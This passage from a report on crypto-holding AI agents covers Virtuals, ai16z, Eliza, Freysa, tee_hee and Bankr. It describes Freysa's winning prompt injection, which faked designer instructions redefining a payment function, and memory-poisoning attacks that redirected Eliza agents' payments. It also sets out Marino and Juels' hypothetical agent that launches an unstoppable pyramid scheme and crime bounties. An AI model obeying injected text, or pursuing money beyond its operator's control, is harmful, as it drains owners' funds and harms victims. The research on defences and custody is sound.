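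The recovery also depended on the team's authority to create new keys and move the remaining funds without the bot's agreement. An agent with sole control of its wallet would have been safe from an attack through the dashboard, but its operator could not have rescued it either.

The transfer was more than ten times the usual maximum Teng gave for an agent's active wallet, and no spending limit stopped it. The limit was evidently a Virtuals practice that independent operators could ignore. Wee Kee had said that aixbt made little use of the platform's infrastructure.

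The aixbt token fell by more than 21% that day, to about $0.094, though other news may have contributed. If the supply was one billion, the figure in the sample settings that Code4rena reproduces, its market capitalisation fell by about $25 million, more than 200 times what the thief took from the operator. Holders bore this paper loss, although they had no claim on the stolen ether.

### How many agents there were

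The platform grew quickly at first. The hosts of the 24 December 2024 podcast counted 11,000 agents and $35 million in fees over two months. A few weeks earlier, Wee Kee had told his team that one good project a week was enough.

Later counts are hard to reconcile. Coin Bureau cites Virtuals' figure of more than 18,000 agents in February 2026. For mid-2026, LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* gives over 44,000 launched projects, while Forkast gives 4,500 agents deployed with the company's GAME software. Forkast's number is smaller than the 2024 total, so it must leave out agents built with other tools. LeoDex's may include every token ever created on Virtuals. If it counted the same thing as Virtuals' figure, there would have been more launches in a few months than in the previous sixteen, and the fee figures show no sign of such a boom.

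Nobody appears to have published a study of how many of these agents did anything beyond posting. The closest thing to an estimate came from Teng, who told Cerebral Valley that the platform had "about 20 really cool, highly differentiated agents", or one in 550 of the total that week. His standard was higher than usefulness, which would lower the count, but he also had the strongest reason to give a large number.

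Virtuals built a system through which agents could sell services. By October 2026 its dashboard showed 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in revenue, an average of $1.79 a job. One agent, Ethy AI, which automates crypto transactions, accounted for almost half the jobs. These are the platform's own figures, and they do not separate outside customers from agents paying one another or show how much of the work people ordered to qualify for rewards. In February 2026 Virtuals had announced a scheme that could pay agents up to $1 million a month. If it had paid the maximum since then, the total would be nearly twice what all the agents had ever earned from jobs.

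Trading fees fell while the services grew. DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* lists about $20 million in fees for the last quarter of 2024, then $19.5 million, $10.8 million and $7 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Coin Bureau's 30-day figure for autumn 2026 is equivalent to about $1.6 million a quarter. DefiLlama's total for late 2024 is well below the $35 million that Teng and the podcast hosts gave. Traders paid the fees in VIRTUAL, which rose sharply that December, so the founders may have valued earlier fees at the higher price.

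In the interview published on 30 November 2024, TechFlow put VIRTUAL's valuation at $400 million. By 24 December the token's market capitalisation had reached as much as $3.5 billion, almost nine times as high.

Figures for the agents' own tokens are less reliable. ChainCatcher reported a market capitalisation of $23.5 million for LUNA just after its price rose to $0.09. A billion tokens at that price would be worth $90 million, so either the price had already dropped or one of the numbers is wrong.

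### What the holders owned

Teng pitched agents as money earners that investors can treat like companies. The platform would "tokenize the potential upside" and let people share in the growth. Others went further and described the tokens as ownership. Binance calls agent tokens "fractional ownership assets", and ChainCatcher wrote that LUNA holders owned the virtual idol and shared in its profits.

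A share in a company gives its owner the legal right to vote out the directors, receive any dividend the company declares and take part of what remains if the business closes. Coin Bureau found that an agent token gives its owner no shares, no title to the software and no enforceable claim on revenue unless the project has written contracts to provide them. Whether regulators should treat such a token as a security anyway is a separate legal question.

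Code4rena's excerpts show that to get a vote, holders of an agent token had to deposit it together with VIRTUAL in the trading pool, then stake (lock up) the receipts they got in return. The launch process staked the first and usually largest batch of receipts. For agents marked as private, nobody else could stake, and the platform could also block staking by blacklisting an agent.

The votes were not secure, either. Eight of the researchers in the audit contest noticed that anyone could stake the smallest possible amount in a large holder's name, appoint themselves as that holder's delegate, and cast all of the holder's votes. Someone who did this repeatedly could collect a majority. Virtuals marked the report as "informative". A majority would have had limited use, because a vote on the blockchain can move funds or change settings in a contract but cannot change a persona's instructions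 on an operator's server.

Buybacks give the co-ownership claim some support. According to Blockworks, when an agent earned a fee through the service system, 60% went to its team and 30% to buying its token on the market. These purchases connect the agent's work to the token's price, so a successful agent could in principle make its holders richer. If the rule had applied to all $4.08 million of reported revenue, it would have produced about $1.2 million of purchases, spread over every agent on the platform. Holders would have benefited only by selling, and they could not have sued anyone if the purchases stopped.

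Some newer launches offer buyers firmer protection. Coin Bureau describes an option called 60 Days, which lets the founder decide after a trial period whether to commit to the project. If the founder declines, the platform winds down the pool and pays conditional refunds, which may be less than the buyers paid. Another option reserves half of the tokens before the public buys any, a quarter for the team and a quarter for programmed fundraising.

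Everything else depended on the operator's goodwill. Wee Kee acknowledged this when TechFlow asked him why joke coins were worth more than projects with real technology. He said buyers of a joke coin only have to believe in a picture, but buying Luna was far riskier: "if I say I'm not doing it tomorrow, that would be disastrous".

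## ai16z: an investment fund fronted by an AI persona

ai16z, which also launched in October 2024, was a pooled crypto fund whose token gave holders a claim on the fund's assets, unlike the agent tokens on Virtuals. The programmer Shaw Walters and several collaborators named it after Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z. Its advertised manager was an AI persona called Marc AIndreessen, and Walters wrote that the goal was to beat the real Andreessen at what he did best.

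### What holders were entitled to

The fund launched on 24 October on daos.fun, a month-old Solana launchpad for funds run by memecoin traders. The launchpad's name comes from "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO), a group whose token holders vote on how to use a common pot of money. SolanaFloor's *From memecoins to meme hedge funds* explains that a fund's creator had one week to raise the capital. Contributors received the fund's tokens, and the creator then traded with their money. According to Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun*, each fund expired after about three months to a year, when holders could destroy their tokens in exchange for a share of the fund's assets. Until then, holders could only get out by finding a buyer for their tokens.

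ai16z raised 420.69 SOL, a number made of two internet jokes. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) puts the sum at $75,000. The fund was due to expire on 24 October 2025.

Under daos.fun's rules, the creator controlled the capital through a smart wallet. The project's first-week recap (elizaOS, 2024) mentions a multi-signature wallet for the creator's funds, but the project does not appear to have published who could sign. The fund's assets had a separate wallet, and a chat summary (elizaOS, 2025) describes a user who mistakenly sent tokens to the "DAO creator" wallet instead. A person or program had swapped them for SOL by the time anyone looked into it.

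### Scoring the tipsters

Walters wanted the persona to invest on tips from the fund's members and to learn whose tips were worth following. ai16z's *X Space Notes* (2024) and elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson* describe the method, which the project called a "marketplace of trust".

A member who held enough ai16z tokens could talk to the persona in a chat channel. To give a tip, the member posted a token's address and stated how confident they were. The software then simulated a purchase and tracked the profit or loss. It converted each member's results into a trust score from 0 to 100 and published the scores on a leaderboard. A bad tip lowered the score much more if the member had been confident in it. When deciding whether to buy on a later tip, the persona would consider the member's score and give more weight to members who held more ai16z.

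That last rule weakens the method, because a rich member with a poor record could still have influence. SolanaFloor pointed out that traders could buy ai16z just to persuade the persona to invest the treasury in coins they already owned. A member could also build up a high score with honest tips, then use it once to sell the fund a worthless token. The project's page lists gaming and collusion among the risks, and proposes moderation, audits and anomaly-detection software.

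Simulated trades can also overstate a tipster's performance. Suppose a token's pool holds $50,000 and 1 million tokens, so the price is 5 cents. A simulation that uses the last price would credit a $50,000 purchase with 1 million tokens, but by the constant-product formula a real purchase would get only 500,000. For a $5,000 purchase, the shortfall would be only 9%. The scores would therefore be a fair guide for a small fund, but a much larger one could not have earned the simulated returns on the same tips.

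### Who made the trades

The fund's description on daos.fun called it "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". Within days, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* objected that people were trading with the money and that a human held the keys. The project's own notes support Protos. On 27 October, Walters and a colleague told listeners on X that the agents were still running on test servers and developers' computers. The developers planned to test the infrastructure first, then simulate trades, and finally make real ones. They hoped to later generate the private keys inside a trusted execution environment, so that they could no longer control the agents themselves.

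The persona's posts were more automated than its investments. The notes of 25 October describe software that wrote posts and replies every few hours without human input, except when something broke. Developers still shaped the character through a file containing a biography, background stories and sample conversations. A team member said in January that the software picked items from this file at random for each reply, so changing one line would affect only some replies. Squiffs reports in *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* that X removed the accounts and Walters's company later sued, alleging that X wanted to get rid of a competitor.

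By early 2025 the project's web page, elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, advertised "the first DAO led by AI agents" and stated that agents used the fund's assets to execute trades. But the same page listed the "autonomous investor" among the products the team was still working on.

The best evidence of who was trading comes from a row that January. Other crypto projects had given the treasury some of their own tokens, which the team called "tributes", and noticed it was selling them. According to summaries of the arguments on the project's Discord server, published by elizaOS (2025), Walters called the sales an emergency measure to protect the ai16z token and pay for development. Somebody had set up a $3 million position in a liquidity pool that threatened the token's price, and the treasury was selling tributes to counter it. Walters said the team had got rid of tokens from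 unknown projects, holdings worth less than $20,000, and holdings that made up less than 5% of a token's supply.

Software wrote these summaries, and they are unreliable on details. They put the annual cost of development at $3 million in one channel and $4 million in another. They also give three accounts of what Walters had done with his DegenAI, the token of another persona he had created: sold it, put it in a liquidity pool, or lost some through the pool and sold some. The summaries are consistent about the treasury sales, though. The next day's summary, also from elizaOS (2025), names Walters as the seller, and in it he defends the sales as his side's decision. Nobody in either summary suggests that Marc AIndreessen had chosen to make them.

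Walters also proposed selling more of the partners' tokens, but withdrew the proposal after objections, according to elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025). So token holders had some influence over the treasury, though they exercised it by complaining to Walters after the first sales.

Software did execute some trades. The undated page about the persona describes a "liquidation phase" in which a program sold tokens. If less than $500,000 of a token changed hands in a day, the program sold at most $500 worth at a time and waited at least five hours between sales. At that rate, a holding worth $240,000 would take about 100 days to sell. Otherwise, the program waited for someone to buy the token and then sold 20% to 40% of the amount bought. It spent 70% of the profits on ai16z tokens and had acquired more than 200,000 of them by the time the page was written, which would have cost less than $500,000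 even at the token's highest price.

A program can follow these rules without a language model, because it doesn't have to read tips or judge whether a token is worth holding. A person had already decided to sell the tokens. The project's pages from these months record no real trade that the persona chose based on members' tips. At the end of January, the new head of DegenAI still called autonomous trading that persona's first priority.

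### A hundred dollars of token for each dollar in the fund

Andreessen noticed the parody within days and posted "GAUNTLET THROWN" with a screenshot of the persona's profile. The token's market capitalisation rose to $96.6 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund held about $1 million. When the market capitalisation then dropped, Protos reported that the fund had lost two thirds of its assets, but the drop was in the token's price.

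Most of the fund's $1 million was in DegenAI, Walters's other token. Somebody had moved a large amount of DegenAI to the fund around the launch, and the fund became its biggest holder. The founders planned to buy more with management fees and the creator's share of profits. Those purchases would support DegenAI's price, on which the value of the fund's assets depended.

The token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, for a market capitalisation of $2.6 billion. A few weeks later, after prices had fallen, the fund's website listed assets of "$25m+", so the fund may have held more at the peak. If it held $25 million then, each dollar spent on the token bought a claim on about one cent of assets, much as in October.

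An ordinary exchange-traded fund can't drift this far from the value of its assets. If its shares become too expensive, dealers exchange assets for new shares and sell those shares at a profit until the price falls. Nobody could do that with ai16z because, according to the project's website, only a vote of the DAO could create more tokens. The right to redeem at expiry gave holders a reason not to sell for much less than their share of the assets, but it didn't stop others from paying a hundred times as much. Someone who bought at the October peak and planned to redeem needed the fund to grow almost a hundredfold within a year to break even, not counting the creator's share of the profits.

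Most buyers probably had no such plan. They may have been betting on Andreessen's attention, on the persona's future as an investor, or on Eliza, the free software for building agents that Walters's team had written to run the persona. Eliza was a success with developers, but token holders had no stake in it. Holding 100,000 tokens also let a buyer become a "partner" and receive free tokens from other projects, though that many cost $247,000 at the peak. The website's figure of more than 45,000 partners must include people who held fewer, since the whole supply of 1.1 billion tokens was enough for only 11,000 partners.

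### From ai16z to a dead token

The fund's name had attracted Andreessen's attention, but it became a problem once the fund was worth billions on paper. According to *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026), his firm demanded a change, and Walters announced the new name, ElizaOS, on 26 January 2025. Two days later, Chris Dixon of a16z's crypto arm said on a podcast that the firm had no connection with the project. By March the token had fallen 92% from its peak.

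The token kept its old name until September 2025, when Walters's company, Eliza Labs, invited holders to swap each ai16z token for six of a new one called elizaOS. The total supply rose tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. If every old token was swapped, holders would receive 6.6 billion new ones, or 60% of the supply, and a 1% stake would shrink to 0.6%. The website had promised that nobody, "even Shaw himself", could create more ai16z without a vote, but this did not prevent the company from replacing ai16z with a token that had a larger supply. The swap opened a month before the fund was due to expire, and holders who took part received another token instead of a share of the fund's assets.

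In April 2026 Burwick Law filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York against Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO and a colleague, Sebastian Quinn-Watson. The lead plaintiff was Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain. The complaint, summarised in ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, alleged losses at a minimum of 3,945 wallet addresses and made several claims, including false advertising. It also alleged that the other 40% of the new supply had gone to private investors, the team and entities the defendants controlled, and that people had operated the supposedly autonomous agent.

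The complaint also alleged that Walters had publicly said the project would not create a new coin when he had already been working on one, called ELIZA, for at least two weeks. The new coin passed $80 million in market capitalisation within an hour of its release on 19 November 2024, while an older coin of the same name lost about 87% of its value. A wallet linked to one of the fund's partners had allegedly sold just before the announcement.

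Both sides of the allegation about the agent could have quoted the project's own words. The project described the fund as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", which was untrue at launch. But its FAQ from the same week said that the persona would execute trades "in the near future", and Walters told listeners on X that Sunday that it wasn't trading yet.

No court decided the question. On 4 August 2026 Walters announced a settlement that gave the rest of the treasury and all the project's other money to a group of holders represented by Burwick Law. He called their claim ridiculous but said the project could not afford to fight it. The amount is not public. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) quotes him telling the remaining holders, "The token is dead. Completely." He said there would be no more purchases to support the price and the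 foundation behind the token was closing.

Walters said that he no longer owned any tokens. In his defence, he wrote that he had once had "$25m in my wallet" and "ran it to 0" when he could have sold. He probably meant his own tokens, though the sum matches the website's figure for the fund's assets. Others did sell, and according to the complaint, the most successful trader had made $39 million by 11 January 2025, more than the website's figure for the whole fund. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's remaining value at about $305,000 in August 2026, almost 99.99% below the peak. That figure may cover only the old tokens that nobody had swapped and leave out the value of the new ones.

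### False memories in Eliza agents

Walters kept the Eliza software, which he said he owned, and continued to develop it. Anyone can use it to build an agent that has a wallet. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how safe such an agent's money would be.

An Eliza agent decides what to do from its context, which is everything the software feeds to the model, including the latest message, outside information, and a stored record of earlier conversations. The researchers found that outsiders could corrupt the context and cause the agent to make payments its owner had never intended. In one test, an agent sent them a small amount of real ether. False entries in the stored record were the more serious problem because they lasted. They could redirect a payment that a different user requested later, even on another platform, because the agent kept one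 memory for all users and platforms.

Eliza kept the private key where the model could not read it, and this protection worked. But the researchers did not need the key, and neither did the thief who took aixbt's ether.

The researchers then compared defences on more than 150 realistic crypto tasks, with over 500 attack cases. Written instructions to distrust outside text stopped the simplest attack but were not enough once the stored record was corrupted. Further training worked considerably better, and the model could still do single-step tasks.

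These were the researchers' own test agents, and the paper gives no evidence that anyone robbed ai16z's treasury this way. The paper also overstates how much money was exposed. According to its introduction, Eliza bots together managed over $25 million, with Marc AIndreessen as a leading example. The project's website gave that figure for the fund, but Walters was selling the fund's donated tokens himself.

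The surest defence the researchers considered was to let an agent receive funds and check its balance but not send anything. They thought many users would find this too limiting, since such an agent can't trade. Marc AIndreessen was at least as limited in October 2024, when people made the trades for the fund it supposedly managed.

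## Freysa and tee_hee: giving an agent sole control of funds

Two projects from late 2024 tried to give an AI persona money that no person could move by hand. Freysa guarded a prize pool, and its designers charged strangers for the chance to talk it into paying out. tee_hee had a crypto wallet and an X account, and its makers set it up so that they never saw the wallet's private key or the account's new password.

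### The Freysa game

The game opened on the Base blockchain on 22 November 2024. Anyone could pay a fee in ether to send a message to Freysa, a language model. Its public instructions, reproduced in Starlog's *Freysa*, included "Under no circumstances agree to give people money." If the model ever called a function named approveTransfer, the software would pay the whole prize pool to the person who had sent the message, and the game would end.

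According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, up to a maximum of $4,500. The prize pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, and received 70% of every fee. The prize was 300 times the price of a message at the start and about 105 times at the end, so even the last message was a reasonable bet for anyone who thought it had a 1% chance of working.

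In the first week, 195 players sent 482 messages. The Block puts the prize at $47,316.05, while onchainlu, in *Freysa*, puts it at $47,148. Both figures are probably the 13.19 ether that Alea Research reports, converted at slightly different exchange rates.

That is somewhat more than the published rules would produce. Under the formula, 482 fees total about $53,000, and adding 70% of that to the initial $3,000 gives $40,000. Ether's price rose during the week, which explains part of the gap. The last fee was $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 7% above the formula's $420. Raising the predicted pool by 7% still leaves it more than $4,000 short, so the designers may have put in more than $3,000 at the start.

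Earlier players had posed as security auditors or made philosophical and emotional appeals. The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, redefined what approving a transfer meant. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Willison describes finding what he believes is the winning conversation in the site's code. The message imitated new instructions from the designers, which said approveTransfer was for accepting money into the treasury. It then offered a $100 contribution. Under that definition, approving the transfer broke no rule, so the model called the function, which released the funds.

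This was prompt injection. Strangers had also tried it on Truth Terminal, but Freysa's output could trigger a payment. Ordinary code could have blocked every payment, but then nobody could have won. The designers deliberately made a written instruction the only obstacle. According to the project's description, as reported by Starlog, safety developers routinely break such instructions.

In *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), the OECD's AI monitor logged the payout as an incident that had caused harm to property. The label doesn't fit well, because the game was advertised as ending with a payout to the winner. The losers were the other players, who had knowingly paid an average of about $270 each.

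### What Freysa's designers controlled

The agent decided only whether a message won. The designers wrote the prompt, the fee formula and the rules for ending the game without a winner. After 1,500 attempts, the game would stop if an hour passed without a new message. The last player would then get 10% of the pool, and the rest would go to all players in proportion to how many messages each had sent.

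The designers also chose the model but did not name it. Players could read the prompt and the code, but they could not check that the same model answered every message.

An automatic payment also doesn't prove who had custody. A smart contract can't run a large language model, so a program elsewhere has to send it the model's decision. Anyone who could sign for that program could have sent the pool to any address.

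The other 30% of the fees came to about $16,000. When The Block asked about the money, a reply in Freysa's name said that half of this share went back to players and half to future games. The developers relayed the questions and answers by e-mail.

The designers changed the rules for each new game. They capped the fee at $20 in the second because the first game had scared many people off. The winner used a similar method to the first winner's and received $12,920. In the third game, the designers hid the prompt at first, then revealed it over seven days. The winner received $20,843 for getting the model to write "I love you".

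According to onchainlu, the designers had moved the signing keys into a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Amazon's cloud by February 2025. They divided the agent's operation into epochs, during which nobody was supposed to be able to alter its code. At the end of an epoch, a committee could approve an update if enough of its members agreed. A new TEE would then load the updated code, check that the old one had been running approved code, generate new keys and take over the agent's memory.

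This protects the funds better than one operator's promise, because a single dishonest committee member can't change anything and outsiders can read the new code. No person had the key between updates, but the committee still had final control of the money, because enough members acting together could approve code that paid it to themselves.

### How tee_hee got its own password

tee_hee's makers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum. Their complaint about Truth Terminal was that followers could not check whether its operator was passing on the model's output faithfully. A promise to forget the password would not help, because people can't forget things on purpose. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the team handed over a wallet and an X account to a program running in a TEE.

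The wallet was easy. The program generated a private key inside the TEE and never sent it out. The X account was harder because people had opened it, and whoever controls the linked e-mail address or phone number can reset the password. The program therefore took over the account in steps:

1. The team gave it the password to an e-mail account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that there was none and changed the password.
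2. Using a browser inside the TEE, it logged in to X and changed that password as well.
3. It linked the X account to the e-mail account, then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtained an access token from X, with which it could post without the browser.

After that, it posted every 30 minutes.

Outsiders could check this through remote attestation, in which the processor's hardware produces a signed certificate called a quote. The quote contains a hash of the software that the TEE loaded. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone could compute the hash of the published software, compare it with the one in the quote, and confirm that the signature traced back to Intel, the processor's maker. The program requested the quote just after changing the passwords and included the name of the X account, which tied the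 quote to that account.

Phala's *truth of AI Agent* acknowledges gaps in the check, even though Phala makes the framework tee_hee ran on and was promoting it. Someone who rebuilt the operating system from its source might not get the same hash, so a careful checker had to inspect the finished version instead. A bigger problem was that the team could not publish the configuration file, because it contained passwords for outside services. Phala's answer was a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about a file without revealing the file. The proof showed that the file named the published program but not what the other settings were, so outsiders had to trust the team about those.

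### Seven days of exclusive control

The team designed tee_hee's exclusive control of the account to last a week, from its launch on 29 October to 5 November 2024. The program would then print the account's credentials to a log, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another AI.

Even during that week, tee_hee depended on people. It ran on a single machine, and the team acknowledged that they could shut it down. Somebody had to pay for the computer and the model. X could suspend the account, and Cock.li could close the mailbox.

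The model was outside the sealed area. The program sent text to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and posted what came back. If someone at OpenRouter had replaced the model's text, the quote would have looked the same. The team said openly that it was trusting OpenRouter, but that reliance weakens its claim to have solved what it called the "mechanical turk problem", the chance that a person is secretly doing the machine's work. Followers could verify that nobody on the team was typing the posts into X, but not that a model had written them.

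Later projects can close this gap. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend TEEs to graphics processors, so the model could run in a sealed area too. The team would still write the prompt and set the schedule. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a rival to Intel's technology, notes that attestation shows what code was loaded, "not that the code is correct".

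A stranger launched a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the team announced the experiment, and traders soon valued it at $45 million. Phala said the attestation made it easy to verify that the token had no link to the agent. The attestation could show that the agent's program contained no code for creating a token, but not whether someone involved in the project had bought $TEE. Nous Research said in its post that the experiment was not affiliated with any token.

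### Attacks on the sealed hardware

A year after tee_hee's launch, researchers showed that someone with physical access to such a machine could fake the evidence. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a device inserted between the computer's memory and its socket. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted pattern. An attacker can work out secrets by watching these patterns long enough.

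TEE.fail worked against TDX, the Intel technology that tee_hee had used. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a quote containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The attack took about 15 minutes.

Flashbots replied that the attacks did not affect its products. The researchers had demonstrated TEE.fail on a laboratory copy of its system, and in production Flashbots restricts who may run the machines. This is a fair defence of a service in a guarded data centre, where an outsider would struggle to attach anything to the memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* also says the technology is not meant to stop such attacks, because it assumes that the company hosting the machine will not physically tamper with it.

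An AI persona has a different problem because its followers may need protection from its own operator. If the operator keeps the machine at home, the TEE protects followers much less than tee_hee's makers assumed in 2024. Renting the machine from a large cloud company helps, but followers then have to trust that company and need some evidence that it really hosts the machine.

Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using only software. A quick fix for the memory attacks is also unlikely. *TEE Anchor* notes that the fix requires changes to the processor, and that Intel discontinued an older design that resisted these attacks, partly because it was slow.

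### Marino and Juels on new routes to harm

A TEE that worked perfectly would raise the opposite worry, that nobody could stop the agent. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that agents with crypto can cause harm in ways that agents with bank accounts cannot. Bill Marino is at the University of Cambridge, and Ari Juels at Cornell Tech. Their argument rests on four properties of blockchains:

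- No bank stands between the owner and the money, so generally nobody can freeze an account or halt a payment.
- Nobody can reverse a completed payment or, in most cases, change a smart contract.
- Addresses do not carry their owners' names.
- A contract pays automatically once its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

Marino and Juels illustrate the danger with an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep taking victims' money even after the agent is shut down. They call this route to harm "autonomy". In the second, "anonymity", investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible. In the third, "automaticity", the agent uses the proceeds to offer a bounty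 for a crime through a smart contract. Criminals can trust the offer without trusting whoever made it, because the contract is certain to pay.

They propose that developers test agents for such behaviour before release, including agents without a wallet, since an agent might learn to make one. They also propose spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, reversible transactions, and kill switches in contracts that agents create.

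Marino and Juels respond to several objections. One is that blockchains are less lawless than they suggest, because issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value such as one dollar, can freeze funds, and exchanges can demand identification when someone converts crypto into ordinary money. Marino and Juels agree that these controls make the harms milder, and several of their defences rely on them. They also accept that better training may shrink the problem by making agents safer.

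The most serious objection is that these are familiar crypto crimes, committed by agents instead of people. People have run pyramid schemes on blockchains for years. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate in huge numbers, make mistakes, and, without being asked, pursue money as a step towards some other goal.

That reply shows why agents could make the harms more common, but it doesn't quite show that the harms are new in kind. A stronger reason to think they are is that police can arrest a human swindler but would have no one to arrest if nobody controlled the agent. Such an agent would have to keep running without its operator. tee_hee could not, because its team could switch it off, and Freysa relied on people to pay for its access to a model. Hu and Rong describe networks that rent out strangers' computers for tokens, which could let an agent run without depending on a single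 host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) presents economically independent agents as the end point of development from today's systems, with technical problems still to solve.

The argument is stronger than the cases cited to support it so far. Marino and Juels cite aixbt's loss as an example of a command injection attack on an agent, but it's more likely that someone broke into the control panel. Hu and Rong credit Truth Terminal with independently obtaining Andreessen's bitcoin, although Ayrey chose its posts and managed its wallet.

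### The case for verifiable custody

The best argument for something like tee_hee is that people caused most of the trouble in the earlier cases. Truth Terminal's followers could not tell whether Ayrey still had a key after the tokens moved to new addresses. ai16z advertised an AI manager while people made the trades. If the keys had been generated inside a TEE and the code published, buyers could have checked for themselves who held the keys and who made the trades. It would also have been much harder for a dishonest operator to empty the wallet.

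This protection is limited. An operator who can't withdraw the money can still buy a token and write a prompt that makes the persona praise it. Nor does the arrangement protect against strangers. Freysa's pool would have gone to p0pular.eth even if the key had been in a TEE, because the model approved the transfer and the software correctly carried it out. Sole control by the agent would also prevent a rescue like the one aixbt's team carried out after the theft.

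Verifiable custody can avoid these drawbacks. Marino and Juels want a human signature or a kill switch, and a TEE can enforce a published rule that includes one. For instance, the program could pay up to $1,000 a day on its own and require two named people to approve anything larger. Followers could check the rule, and no single operator could secretly bypass it as long as the hardware remained secure. Freysa's committee and tee_hee's seven-day limit were partial versions of this idea.

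Hu and Rong see a further problem when no such person exists. They describe a spectrum of "infrastructural hardness", or how strongly the technology resists intervention. As hardness increases, responsibility spreads among designers, hosts, token holders and those who govern the blockchain, until none of them can fully answer for the agent. They cite Spore.fun, where agents create new agents and run on Phala's TEE cloud, and say that even the person who launches an agent there cannot shut it down alone. This helps protect an honest agent from a greedy operator, but it also makes it harder for an operator to stop a harmful agent they regret launching.

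### The projects since 2024

Nobody appears to have published an account of what happened to tee_hee when its week ended. The idea spread quickly. Shaw Walters, who hoped to put the keys of ai16z's agents in a TEE, reposted it on the evening of the launch.

Freysa lasted longer and grew. Its first five games paid out over $103,000, and a sixth began in February 2025. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes the sixth game as an 18-day online town hall in which more than 1,200 AI "Twins" represented players, with a prize pool above $200,000. Eternis, the company behind Freysa, then moved towards selling tools. Coinranking's *What is Freysa (FAI)?* describes a platform for agents that hold their own keys, along with products such as Silo. Agent Community describes Silo as privacy infrastructure built on TEEs. By March 2026, nobody had changed the original game's public code for about ten months.

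Freysa also got its own token, FAI. Onchainlu put its market capitalisation at about $221 million in February 2025 and noted that the project had said little about what the token was for. Around the start of September 2026, The Block's *Freysa AI (FAI) USD Price* showed a market capitalisation of $20.2 million and a price 97% below its peak.

Businesses now use TEEs for a more modest purpose. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service that keeps a wallet's key in a TEE to protect it from both intruders and the agent. The agent can request signatures but never has the key. Turnkey checks each request against a policy before signing, and it limits what the agent may spend.

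## Agents with spending power in 2025 and 2026

Bankr, a trading bot on X, had much looser rules than Turnkey when it became popular in early 2025. A user could tag it in a public post and ask it to buy, send or create a token, and it carried out the request from a wallet linked to the user's X account. It also acted on posts from the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

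### How a reply from Grok became a token

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to suggest a name and ticker for a token to create with Bankr. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Bankr's software treated the reply as a request and created the token on the Base blockchain through Clanker, a program that issues tokens and opens their liquidity pools.

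At the time of the launch, Bankr let an account create tokens only if its wallet held 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, and Grok's wallet held too few. CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* reports that someone from Bankr's community sent it the missing tokens. Users then got Grok to launch 16 more tokens in the same way, hoping to profit from Grok's name.

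Accounts differ on who launched DRB. Peaster (2025) writes in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the user deployed it. Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, credits Grok with getting itself a wallet and launching DRB to raise money for US national debt relief. But Privy was advertising its product, and ForkLog quotes Grok giving a more ordinary explanation, that the name and ticker were short, memorable and in line with crypto conventions. Peaster's version, however, doesn't explain why the creator's share of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet instead of the user's. Bankr must have counted Grok's account as the creator, although the user had wanted a token.

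CoinGlass gives the creator's share as 0.25% of "swap fees", but it must mean 0.25% of the amount traded. ChainCatcher reports that Grok's wallets took in more than $500,000. If that were 0.25% of the fees, traders would have paid $200 million in fees, several times what DRB was ever worth. A 0.25% share of the amount traded implies $200 million in trades, or about $2,000 for each of the 96,000 traders Privy counted in DRB's first two weeks.

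When the fees passed $200,000, the team behind Base announced that "AI is owning wallets". Bankr's founder, known as Deployer, disagreed and made Bankr stop responding to Grok, so Grok's posts could no longer transfer its tokens. In an interview quoted by Coinlive, he said that Grok was "not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet".

### The loss from Grok's wallet

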